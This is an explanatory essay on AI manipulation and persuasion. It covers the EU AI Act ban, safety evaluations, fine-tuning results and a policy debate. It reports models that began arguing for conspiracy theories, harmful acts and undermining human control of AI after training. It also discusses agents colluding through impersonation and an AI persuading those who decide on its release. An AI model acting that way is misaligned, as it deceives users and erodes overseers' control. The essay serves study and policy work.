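Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

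*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ban covers systems whose objective or effect is manipulative. A company therefore can't escape it just by showing that it meant no harm. But the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about whether the ban covers a model that became manipulative in training without anyone intending it.

Article 5 allows AI to persuade people with accurate reasons, even if it does so far better than any human. It also doesn't ban manipulation that causes only minor harm, or ordinary advertising practices that comply with other laws. The Act as a whole exempts research and testing before release, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include the AI that advises generals in *AI 2027*.

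A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 for governments. The report concludes that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content. It also finds documented cases of people using AI for manipulation in the real world, but says the practice isn't yet widespread and may grow as models improve. The report discusses manipulation under malicious use and treats loss of control separately, as Google does.

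### How developers and researchers test for manipulation

A test can measure an AI's efficacy (whether it succeeds in changing people's beliefs or behaviour) or its propensity (how often it tries). Google DeepMind (2026) measured both in a study with human participants, published in March. The researchers recorded people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to an AI explicitly instructed to manipulate, an AI without such instructions, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act. Finally, they debriefed the participants, who may have been misled during the study. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had already included manipulation among its risk domains.

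Chang and colleagues measured only propensity, so they could use a simulated user instead of a person. Their test contains 600 claims in six categories, from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts. The simulated user first expresses doubt about a claim, and the researchers check whether the model's reply tries to change the user's mind. Unlike an earlier version of the test, this one didn't tell models to persuade, because the researchers wanted to know whether a model would start persuading on its own.

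The researchers first tried to shift the model's personality towards traits such as "evil" or sycophancy by adjusting its internal activity while it was running. This had no consistent effect on how often it tried to persuade, but further training did. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 1,000 truthful arguments for harmless claims, and another on answers typical of an evil character.

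| Share of claims for which the model tried to persuade | Original model | Trained on harmless persuasion | Trained on "evil" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The middle column is the most worrying for an ordinary company, which might train a shopping assistant to be persuasive and get a model that also argues for conspiracy theories. After such training, the model tested told a user who supported legal limits on AI that these limits could stifle progress. But only the rise for conspiracy theories is clearly too large to be chance. If each category holds 100 claims, the rise from 25 to 33 per cent is eight claims and the rise from 0 to 4 per cent is four. The results also come from a single small model.

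Larger models can be less willing to argue for harmful claims when their developers work on the problem. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since replaced, hardly ever tried to persuade users of plainly harmful claims, but that Gemini 3 Pro had got worse. In August 2025, even the most cautious of four older models had tried in about a quarter of such cases.

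A simulated user is good enough for a test of propensity, because the model only needs something to reply to, but it can't show whether a person would have changed their mind. This problem is more serious when the simulated user's change of opinion is the result being measured. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models shift the opinions of other language models. They found that newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than older ones. Their training method reduced opinion shifts by up to 62 per cent by making the target models harder to persuade. This could protect AI agents that deal with each other, but it doesn't protect people.

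### What a test of both abilities would need

None of these evaluations measures planning and persuasion in one task. Liu and colleagues test persuasion, strategic deception and self-replication in separate experiments. An earlier edition of their report came closer by also covering collusion, in which several AI agents use impersonation and social engineering to obtain money or information illegally. The 2026 edition did not update that section. Diplomacy and Blood on the Clocktower require both abilities, but the stakes are imaginary and most of the recent games had no human players.

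A proper test of the two abilities together would give the AI a goal that it could reach only with several people's help, and let it decide whom to approach, in what order and with what request. The participants would need something real to lose by helping, and the chance to talk to each other or report the AI. Otherwise a refusal would have no consequences for the AI, and careful planning would hardly matter.

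The researchers would also have to vary the two abilities independently. In one condition, the AI would make its own plan and write its own messages. In the other three, a weak planner would choose the targets, a weak writer would draft the messages, or both. Suppose the AI reached its goal in 10 per cent of runs with neither ability, 25 per cent with planning alone, 30 per cent with persuasion alone and 60 per cent with both. Planning alone would add 15 points and persuasion alone 20, so the two together should reach 45 per cent if they did not interact. The result of 60 per cent, 15 points higher, would be evidence for premise 3, that the abilities strengthen each other.

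Such a test would be expensive. Detecting an extra 15 points with 80 per cent reliability would take about 250 runs in each of the four conditions. With five people in each run, that comes to about 5,000 participants, each needed for longer than a ten-minute chat. Developers that release a new model every few months therefore have a reason to prefer simulated targets. They could use simulations to choose the most informative conditions and then test only those with people.

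### Product policy or severe risk

The case for treating persuasion as an ordinary matter of product policy is partly that most persuasion is harmless. A threshold for persuasive ability would also apply to a model that was good at persuading smokers to quit. Harm depends on who uses the model and for what, which a company learns only after release. Laboratory scores are also a poor guide to influence outside the laboratory, as the campaigns found when their texts went unanswered. And a false belief usually spreads slowly enough for journalists, rivals and courts to respond, whereas a virus cannot be recalled once released. Google accepts part of this argument when it recommends only moderate security.

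The argument for treating persuasion as a severe risk is that an AI might need to persuade only the few people who decide whether to release it or connect it to weapons. A society can correct a false rumour over several months, but it may get no second chance after a decision like that. Product rules are also weakest against the AI itself. A ban on political campaigning can deter customers, who could lose their accounts, but it gives a misaligned model no reason to stop. Developers also can't monitor a model that has been stolen or published for anyone to download.

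A company could accept both arguments, since they are about different things. Restricting customers and monitoring use after release are reasonable defences against propaganda and fraud. But they are a poor substitute for testing, before a model is used in a laboratory or a ministry, how often it can persuade a responsible person to approve something they should refuse. OpenAI could add that question to its research list without claiming that persuasion meets all five of its criteria, and Google could extend its manipulation threshold to internal use. Neither change would require evidence that AI can sway an election.
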